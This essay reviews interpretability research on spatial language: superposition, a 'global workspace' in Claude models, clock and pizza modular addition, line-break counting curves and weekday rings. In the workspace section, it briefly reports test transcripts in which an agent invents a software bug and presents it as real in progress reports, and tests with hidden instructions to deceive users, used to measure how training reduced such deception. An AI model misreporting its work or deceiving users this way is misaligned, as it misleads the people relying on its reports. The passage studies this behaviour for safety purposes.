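The superposition hypothesis is that networks hold more features than there are numbers in their states. Researchers often say that a network "packs" its features into a limited space. Unlike most container descriptions, this one has an exact mathematical meaning.

Three features can share a state of two numbers if each has its own vector:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

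The cosine between any two of these is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, the state is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and after a ReLU they become 1, 0 and 0, so the output identifies which feature is present. If the first two are present together, the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are still detectable, but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

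If each feature has a unit vector (a vector of length 1), a second feature, when present, changes the readout for the first by the cosine between their vectors. The number of features that can coexist with little interference, when only a few are present at a time, therefore depends on how many unit vectors of $d$ numbers can have pairwise cosines below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Random vectors give a surprisingly large answer. For two random unit vectors, a standard bound says that

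$$P(\cos > \varepsilon) \le \exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2).$$

Among $N$ vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs whose cosine exceeds $\varepsilon$ is less than

$$\frac{N^2}{2}\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2).$$

If $N = \exp(d\varepsilon^2/4)$, then $N^2$ cancels the exponential and this number is 1/2, so at least half of all random choices of $N$ vectors contain no such pair. For $d = 4096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives exp(10.24), or about 28,000 vectors, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. If one also excludes cosines below −0.1, the same argument gives about 19,800.

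The result depends enormously on the tolerance:

| Largest cosine allowed, with 4,096 numbers | Vectors that the formula guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | about 600,000,000,000,000,000 |

The formula gives 13 for vectors chosen at random. A careful choice can do better, since 4,096 vectors can all be at right angles. The table does show where the suitcase image fails: unlike a suitcase's fixed volume, a state's capacity for features is not definite until someone decides how much interference is acceptable.

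Interference also grows with the number of features present. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/64. If 25 other features are present at full strength, their effects on one readout partly cancel and come to about 5/64, or 0.08. If 4,096 are present, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal from the feature itself. In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that sparse concepts can share dimensions "without interference", by the logic of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a shorter list of sums. Exact recovery is possible under certain conditions, but it requires a procedure that looks for the list with the fewest nonzero entries. A layer that begins with a single weighted sum picks up the interference along with the signal.

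In some parts of a network, cosines depend on the choice of coordinates, but one can define superposition without cosines. Let the network add $v_j$ to the state when feature $j$ is present, and let $r_i$ be the weights of the readout that detects feature $i$. Superposition then means that there are more features than numbers in the state, that each $r_i \cdot v_i$ is 1, and that $r_i \cdot v_j$ is small whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. These products stay the same when a linear change of coordinates transforms the vectors and readouts together. The calculation shows only that many features can meet these conditions. Whether training produces such features is an empirical question.

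### The workspace

The study that prompted the commentaries uses a more ambitious container word, "workspace". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. The paper takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

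Their definition begins with a measurement called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. For a layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute how the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ affects the final state at the same token or a later one, $t'$, and average over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

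For a layer that adds max(0, *x* − 1) to a single number *x*, the Jacobian is 1 when *x* is below 1 and 2 when it is above. If *x* is below 1 for half the prompts and above 1 for the other half, the average Jacobian is 1.5. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual readouts gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the state is, on average, "disposed to make the model say". Each token's score is roughly a readout of the state, and the weights in that readout are called the token's J-lens vector.

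The "J-space" is the set of all sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a non-negative number. It isn't a vector space, because the opposite of a member is generally not a member, and the sum of two members can need more than 25 vectors. Saying that "spider" is in the workspace means that the state is close to a sum of this kind that includes the vector for "spider". The definition is therefore dispositional, although the name suggests a room.

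Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these vectors do what global workspace theory expects of conscious information. In most of the tests they exchanged one J-lens vector for another while the model was running:

| Expected property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report it. | Ask the model to think of a sport and name it, and exchange "soccer" for "rugby". | It names rugby. |
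| Instructions affect it. | Tell the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a painting. | "Orange" has the top J-lens score in several layers. |
| Reasoning uses it. | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and exchange "spider" for "ant". | The answer changes from 8 to 6. |
| Many tasks can use it. | Ask for the capital, language and continent of France, and exchange "France" for "China". | All three answers change to those for China. |
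| Automatic tasks don't need it. | Ask for text in the same language as a Spanish passage, and exchange "Spanish" for "French". | The model continues in Spanish. |

The exchanges didn't always work. On 50 questions that required an unstated step, like the one about the spider, they produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the test with countries and similar categories, 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, and 101 did when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the change.

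Another experiment gives better evidence that these vectors are special. Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors they had found without the J-lens and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet when they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same magnitude. Outside Anthropic, Nanda reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

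### What the word "workspace" adds

The J-lens vectors use the same numbers in the state as everything else, so there is no separate place of the kind "workspace" suggests. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with the brain, where their version of the theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections.

Although a workspace also seems to have a fixed number of slots, counting active J-lens vectors is a poor way to count ideas. At a typical token in the middle layers, about 25 vectors are active above the level of chance. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 scores in at least one middle layer, and only one or two were in any single layer. When the list named 80 things of one kind, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't yet read. Gurnee and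 colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through many related words.

The model also doesn't use everything in the workspace for every task, though readers might expect it to. With the Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" had high J-lens scores in every task. Exchanging it for "French" changed the answer when the model was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length although no number had a high score. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did have high scores, and exchanging them changed the answer.

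The name also implies a unified mechanism. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, which also requires specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast.

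Butlin and colleagues doubt that there is a single stream, partly because of the method. The J-lens picks out vectors that have a large effect on later outputs, so it is less surprising that those vectors affect many parts of the network. Gurnee and colleagues did find attention heads that pass these vectors between tokens more strongly and faithfully than others. When they removed the top 1% of such heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had added to its state fell from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads had no such effect. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the supposed stream.

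The theory behind the name did suggest useful experiments. According to the theory, information enters the brain's workspace by "ignition", a sudden switch to one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out in a first draft that nobody had shown this for the J-space, and proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at different contrasts. In a later analysis, Gurnee and colleagues instead used ambiguous inputs, mixing the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the state varied smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them at some threshold. This result can be described without mentioning a workspace, but the comparison with the brain gave people a reason to look for it.

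Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that training a model on what it would say about a situation should change how it acts when nobody asks. They interrupted tasks to ask Haiku 4.5 for a reflection and trained it to give ethical ones. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

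In a second set of tests, with hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the vectors for a similar list of words undid only part of that drop. Both experiments support the claim that vectors that make the model likely to use certain words later also affect what it does now. That claim was enough to predict the result, whether or not there is a single workspace that broadcasts to the rest of the network.

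## Restating geometric findings without spatial words

One can replace "stored in" or "workspace" with a statement about what a model would do under certain conditions, and lose very little. Geometric findings are harder to restate this way. Researchers report that a network represents hours as points on a circle, or character counts as points on a curve, and these shapes seem to explain how the network gets its answers.

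### Clock arithmetic

On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. This is addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out what the trained weights compute. They describe the transformers' method as converting addition into "rotation about a circle".

For a twelve-hour clock, such a network would represent each hour *a* by two numbers:

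$$C(a) = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{12}, \qquad S(a) = \sin\frac{2\pi a}{12}$$

On a plot, the twelve pairs lie on a circle. Hour 12 is (1, 0), hour 3 is (0, 1) and hour 10 is (0.5, −0.87). To add two hours, the network uses the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

$$C(a+b) = C(a)C(b) - S(a)S(b)$$
$$S(a+b) = S(a)C(b) + C(a)S(b)$$

For 10 and 3, the first line gives 0.5×0 − (−0.87)×1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87×0 + 0.5×1 = 0.5. The pair (0.87, 0.5) belongs to hour 1. The network then computes a readout for each possible answer *c*, equal to *C*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the right hour and less than 1 for every other hour.

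Without spatial words, the finding is that the network has two functions that repeat every twelve hours and a rule for combining their products. The rule would work just as well if *C* and *S* were two columns of a printed table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the sines and cosines as a means of carrying out an algorithm that is "conceptually" about rotations. One can check whether the plain version loses anything by going through the conclusions a reader might draw from the clock.

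| Conclusion from the clock picture | The same claim about *C* and *S* | Does it follow from the plain version? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve hours later, the hand is back where it began. | Both functions repeat after 12. | Yes |
| The order of two turns doesn't matter. | Exchanging *a* and *b* leaves both results the same. | Yes |
| A near miss lands on the hour next door. | The second-highest readouts, 0.87, belong to the hours just before and after. | Yes, for this network |
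| The hand passes 11 and 12 on its way from 10 to 1. | There is none. | No |
| Any network with hours on a circle adds by turning. | There is none. | No |

The plain version supports the correct conclusions but not the last two, which are false. The network computes the pair for hour 1 without first computing the pairs for 11 and 12.

The conclusion about near misses often fails in trained networks, because the numbers can go round the circle out of numerical order. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. On one circle in one network, adding 1 to a number moves it 17 places out of 59. This puts 7 next to 0, because 7 × 17 is 119, two full turns plus one place. A near miss on that circle would be wrong by 7. The network combines several circles with different orders, so that only the right answer scores well on all of them.

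A linear change of coordinates turns the circle into an ellipse. If a programmer multiplies the first number of every pair by 3 and adjusts the later weights, hour 12 becomes (3, 0) and hour 3 stays at (0, 1). Neighbouring hours were all 0.52 apart, but now the distance varies from 0.64 to 1.51. The ellipse is still a closed loop, because both numbers still repeat after twelve hours and no two hours share a pair.

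"Rotation" no longer fits now that the circle is an ellipse, but the algebraic description still holds. In the original numbers, multiplying a pair by the matrix with rows (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87) adds an hour. In the new numbers, the matrix has rows (0.87, −1.5) and (0.17, 0.87). In each case, a single matrix adds an hour to every pair, and applying it twelve times returns each pair to its starting value. This remains true after any reversible linear change, so here the algebra describes the network better than the circle does.

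### One circle, several computations

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention and added numbers by the product rule. The other had constant attention shares, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. It also had its numbers on circles, but it averaged the two pairs and then used ReLUs to do the work of an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. For a twelve-hour clock, the two kinds of readout would be:

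$$\text{clock: } C(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{12}\right| C(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is 0 when the two hours are six apart. The pairs for 1 and 7 average to (0, 0), and so do the pairs for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in each network. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's didn't depend on the difference. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's readouts, and the clock formula for about 75%.

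Someone who knew only that both networks had circles could not have predicted this. But the pizza algorithm can also be described spatially. The averages fall inside the circle, and each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. Spatial language can therefore distinguish the two methods if it describes what the network does with the points as well as where they lie.

Later researchers question how different the methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues in algebraic terms that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a rule for recovering a number from its remainders. (For example, 5 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4.) *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues in geometric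 terms that such networks share one mapping from a torus, a doughnut-like surface, to the readouts. With either vocabulary, researchers still have to decide how small a difference can be and still count as a different algorithm.

In a large language model, the circle may play no part in the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 in ordinary base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12 as the circular structure of its states for the months would suggest. The features it uses for the sum repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and it uses the same ones for other addition tasks. The nonspatial description "periodic functions with a product rule" would also have misled a reader here if the writer had assumed a period of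 12.

Algebra made the circle visible in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had found that these networks seemed to use every frequency at once, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the numbers in their usual order instead of as successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their places in this list, 2 and 3, and reading off the fifth entry. It is 5, which is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the analysis used this order, the network's embedding became simple and its neurons fell into groups by frequency, a pattern that a plot in numerical order would have hidden.

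### Counting characters in a line

Clock networks are small, and people designed their task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, a skill it learned from ordinary documents. The model has to predict whether the next word fits on the line, but its input consists of tokens without character counts. When Gurnee and colleagues reformatted prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model put line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

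Researchers averaged the model's states after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six weighted sums of the state captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. On a plot, the averages form a twisting curve, a little like a spring. This means the six sums change smoothly as the count grows, and each count has its own combination. A single readout could predict the count, accounting for 98.5% of the variation in the count, but that doesn't mean the model represents the count along a straight line.

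To detect the end of a line, certain attention heads compare the count with the line width, which the model represents at the line-break tokens. Their query matrix acts on the count, their key matrix acts on the width, and the attention score is highest when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues say the heads "twist" one curve to line it up with the other.

A toy version with two numbers per count shows what twisting amounts to. Let the query for count *i* be the cosine and sine of 2*i* degrees, and let the key for width *k* be the cosine and sine of 2(*k* − 5) degrees. By the same product rule as on the clock, their dot product is

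$$\cos\big(2(k - i - 5)^\circ\big)$$

For a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 45 and 0.64 at a count of 20. If the model used one number for the count and one for the width, the score would be their product, which would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. A second number for each makes the comparison possible, and we can explain why without mentioning a curve.

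One such head can't distinguish all the values that matter. The head that Gurnee and colleagues label 0, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the values that matter. In a later layer, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a single readout can compare them. On real text, that readout ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

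Several experiments tested this account by changing the model's states or its input:

- Removing the six sums from an early layer harmed the model's predictions substantially only when the next token was a line break.
- In one prompt, the line held 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", no longer fitted. Replacing the six sums with their averages for other counts was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
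- Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in a format for listing changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs that they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few strong ones mostly looked like code.

None of these predictions needs a spatial word. Someone who knew only the six sums and the heads' scores would expect all three results.

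The curve also has ripples, which seem to need a geometric explanation. A probe for a count of 60 responds most strongly at 60, falls off on either side and then rises again a little further out. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as the result of bending a long curve into few dimensions, and they simulated it with points on a sphere that attract their neighbours and repel the rest. They also give an algebraic explanation. If each count should resemble only its neighbours, its similarity to other counts forms a sharp peak, which can be written as a sum of waves. A model with only a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves, and any sharp peak built from too few waves has ripples around it.

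Gurnee and colleagues describe the same states both with the curve and with ten features, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They regard the two descriptions as equivalent, apart from small reconstruction errors. But in their view the feature description is longer and harder to understand, because it breaks the computation into many small pieces and interactions. They call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax".

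### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

A researcher who draws a curve through a set of points may also be claiming something about the points in between. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make such a claim for several concepts in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the states at a late layer for each answer, and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages.

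When they changed the state step by step along the curve, the most probable answer went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some of their tasks, unrelated tokens also became more likely than any expected answer. Distances along the curve matched distances between the model's output probabilities better than straight-line distances did. For people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 along straight lines.

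In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the states between those for the days are meaningful to the model. They changed the state at layer 2, so that most of the network would still process it. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had made their changes at layer 28, close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response.

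Points between Monday and Tuesday on the ring might stand for a time of day, such as late on Monday. Mentioning a time shifted the model's state around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. But phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state halfway to the next day and asked the model to predict an hour, the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a different direction, taken from prompts about early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

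Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the state inwards from one of the two days, not around towards the other, which suggests that the points in between don't represent uncertainty either. In 32,799 excerpts from web text, the states for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted the states for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, the states formed seven clusters.

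They conclude that the model has seven discrete states in a circular arrangement, but caution that low sensitivity to small changes may not reliably mark the states a model really uses, and that part of the step pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days. They also note that weekdays are already a discrete concept.

Quantities that vary continuously may behave differently. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that predicts numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and was steered from a mean of 300 towards 500. A straight-line change made the predicted spread too large, while a change along the fitted curve kept it about right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs also change smoothly along curves for colour and temperature.

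In plain words, the weekday finding is that each of the seven average states most resembles the averages for the day before and the day after. Readers might infer a claim about late Monday from the word "ring", but not from that sentence. Still, Gupta and colleagues corrected the ring with another spatial image, "spokes", which works well because it fits both the seven directions and the way uncertain states move inwards.

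### What "manifold" claims

Researchers often call such curves manifolds. In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space around each of its points, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, note that neuroscientists use "neural manifold" for a broad range of structures, including clouds of points, and that these are often not mathematical manifolds because the data are noisy and experimenters sample only some of the possible inputs.

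In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) insist that neuroscientists should not use "subspace" and "manifold" interchangeably. A subspace is roughly linear, and the researcher's method of analysis defines it. A manifold has a reproducible shape, possibly curved, which the researcher has to infer from the data.

One can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so the claim that a language model's vectors for the weekdays lie on a one-dimensional manifold would be true even if the vectors were random. The claim becomes testable if the curve can predict states that weren't used to fit it. With 150 character counts, for example, one could fit the curve to the average states for the even counts and check whether it passes close to those for the odd ones. Without spatial words, the test is whether one can accurately estimate the average state for 43 from the average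 states for 42 and 44.

### Four vocabularies without space

If researchers gave up spatial words, they would have several other ways to describe the same computations.

| Vocabulary | Clock addition | Line breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Bare arithmetic | Every product and sum for a given pair of hours | Every number that the model computes for a given text |
| Program | Return *a* + *b* modulo 12. | Break the line if the next word has more characters than remain. |
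| Finite automaton | 12 states and a table with 144 entries | 22,500 states for counts and widths up to 150 |
| Causal abstraction | A variable for the sum, matched to part of the network's state | Variables for count and width, matched to parts of the state |

Describing a network only by its arithmetic explains little because it leaves nothing out. The description is a separate list of numbers for each input, and it doesn't show which of them would matter for another input.

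A program is much shorter. It suits the finding about months especially well, since "add, then convert" is a program with two steps and an intermediate value of 14. But a program that only states the task would be the same for the clock and pizza networks, and a reader could not predict from it that one of them has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Nor could a reader predict from the one-line program for line breaking that "@@" would disturb the count. A longer program could include these details, but someone would first have to find them in the network.

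A finite automaton is a list of states with a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Each state is only a label, not a list of numbers. Barez and colleagues trace today's circuit research back to the early 1990s, when researchers began extracting automata from recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and update a vector after each. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with L\*, an algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query.

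L\* uses two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, which is difficult to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed automaton with a simplified, finite version of the network.

An automaton has no distances, so it is a natural way to describe seven discrete weekdays. It is less suitable for character counts, because its table doesn't show that 42 is similar to 43. Probes of Haiku's early states typically miss the true count by about five characters. A description that includes order or distance would lead us to expect such small errors, but a list of 22,500 unrelated labels would not.

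Causal abstraction is the most general of the four, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes down an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network's state, and checks that changing a variable has the same effect in both. Suppose a network adds three numbers on a 12-hour clock, and the proposed algorithm first computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. For inputs 10, 3 and 2, *s* is 1 and the answer is 3. For inputs 2, 2 and 5, *s* is 4. The researcher replaces the part of the network's state that supposedly holds *s* in the first run with the same part from the second run. Under the algorithm, the answer should now be 4 + 2 = 6. If the network also gives 6, and matches the algorithm on many other pairs of runs, this counts as evidence that it uses the algorithm.

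Concepts rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers first rewrite a layer's numbers with a reversible mapping, usually a rotation or reflection, and then look for *s* among the new numbers. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible mapping is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

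The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs give different states and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some state. A powerful enough mapping can then recover the input from the state, compute *s* itself, and output a new state that makes the network give the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the mapping performed.

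Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used the task with Mary and John from the research on circuits, and an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a complex nonlinear mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights on examples that hadn't been used to fit the mapping. This included models of sizes that can't do the task even after training. With linear mappings, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

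So researchers can describe causal abstraction without spatial words, but they still have to limit the mappings, and in practice they do this by assuming that the network represents variables linearly. This resembles the earlier question of which changes of coordinates count as mere rewriting. A researcher who avoids the word "subspace" still has to decide whether the claim depends on linear structure.

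### The elimination argument

These cases suggest a general argument against the need for spatial words:

1. A network's states are lists of numbers, and every geometric term with a definition, such as "distance", "subspace" or "closed curve", has one in terms of those numbers.
2. Replacing a term with its definition leaves the consequences of a sentence unchanged.
3. So nobody needs spatial words to state a geometric finding about a network.

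The argument is sound for defined terms. Some definitions are long, and "closed curve" takes more words to define than "angle", but researchers already rely on these definitions whenever they compute something. Other spatial phrases, such as "a map of meaning", may have no definition. A phrase without one can't be translated, but dropping it loses no definite claim.

The translation works in both directions, since one can also restate the product rule for *C* and *S* as a fact about rotations without losing anything. The argument therefore doesn't show that algebra is the true description and geometry only decoration. It also concerns only what researchers can state, so someone might accept every step and still hold that people need the pictures to do the research.

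### The indispensability reply

According to this reply, nobody would have found the algebra, or would understand it now, without the picture. The line-break study gives this some support. After finding one boundary head and thinking about the shape of its output, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that other heads must supply the missing curvature. They could have reached the same prediction by noticing that the head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but they report reaching it by thinking about curvature.

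The rest of the history gives less support to spatial metaphors, because each finding also depended on a calculation that involved no picture. Gurnee and colleagues began by fitting probes for a single number, in effect looking for a straight line, and made little progress. They then found the separate features, noticed that several were active at once with different strengths, and only then suspected a curve. They doubt they could have reached a clear account without the features. Nanda and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which splits the network's numbers into repeating waves, and confirmed the algorithm by removing some of the waves. For multiplication, the useful step was choosing the right algebraic transform.

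It is harder to judge whether people can understand the results without pictures, because none of these researchers compared readers who had a picture with readers who didn't. Most people learn arithmetic modulo 12 from a clock face, but they can also learn it from the months. A child who knows which month follows which can count six months on from August without imagining a circle. They have to grasp that adding twelve makes no difference, and a circle is one way to convey that.

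### Intuition in many dimensions

Spatial pictures can be unreliable. People picture things in two or three dimensions, but a state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and some intuitions don't carry over. Superposition relies on many more nearly perpendicular vectors than those intuitions suggest, and volume also behaves unexpectedly in high dimensions.

If one shrinks a ball in *d* dimensions to 99% of its radius, its volume shrinks by a factor of 0.99 to the power *d*. The rest of the volume lies within 1% of the surface:

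| Dimensions | Share of the volume within 1% of the surface |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 4,096 | All but about one part in a billion billion |

A thin shell at the surface of a ball contains little of the ball's volume in three dimensions but nearly all of it in 4,096. This can be stated without spatial words. If someone chooses 4,096 numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, favouring no combination over another, the squares will almost certainly add up to more than 0.98.

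A related mistake in experiments that mix two states is to assume that the midpoint between two normal states is also normal. In three dimensions, the midpoint between two typical points of a cloud is usually an ordinary point of that cloud. Suppose instead that a vector has 4,096 numbers, each varying independently around 0 in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every such vector has a length between 62 and 66, but the midpoint of two of them has a length of about 45, which makes it unlike anything in the data. Real states aren't made of independent numbers, and normalisation removes differences in length before a layer uses the state, so this can't by itself explain why straight-line steering fails. But it is a reason to distrust the assumption before any experiment.

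Mathematicians do learn better mental images as they get used to high dimensions, which is a fair defense of pictures. But those images come from the calculation, which here only requires raising 0.99 to a power. Someone relying on intuition about three dimensions would have confidently given the wrong answer.

Drawings can also mislead. A plot of the weekday ring shows two numbers and leaves out the other 4,094. Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation between hours was not captured by the two plotted numbers, so a reader who looked for the time of day in the gaps between the days, as would be natural, would miss almost all of it.
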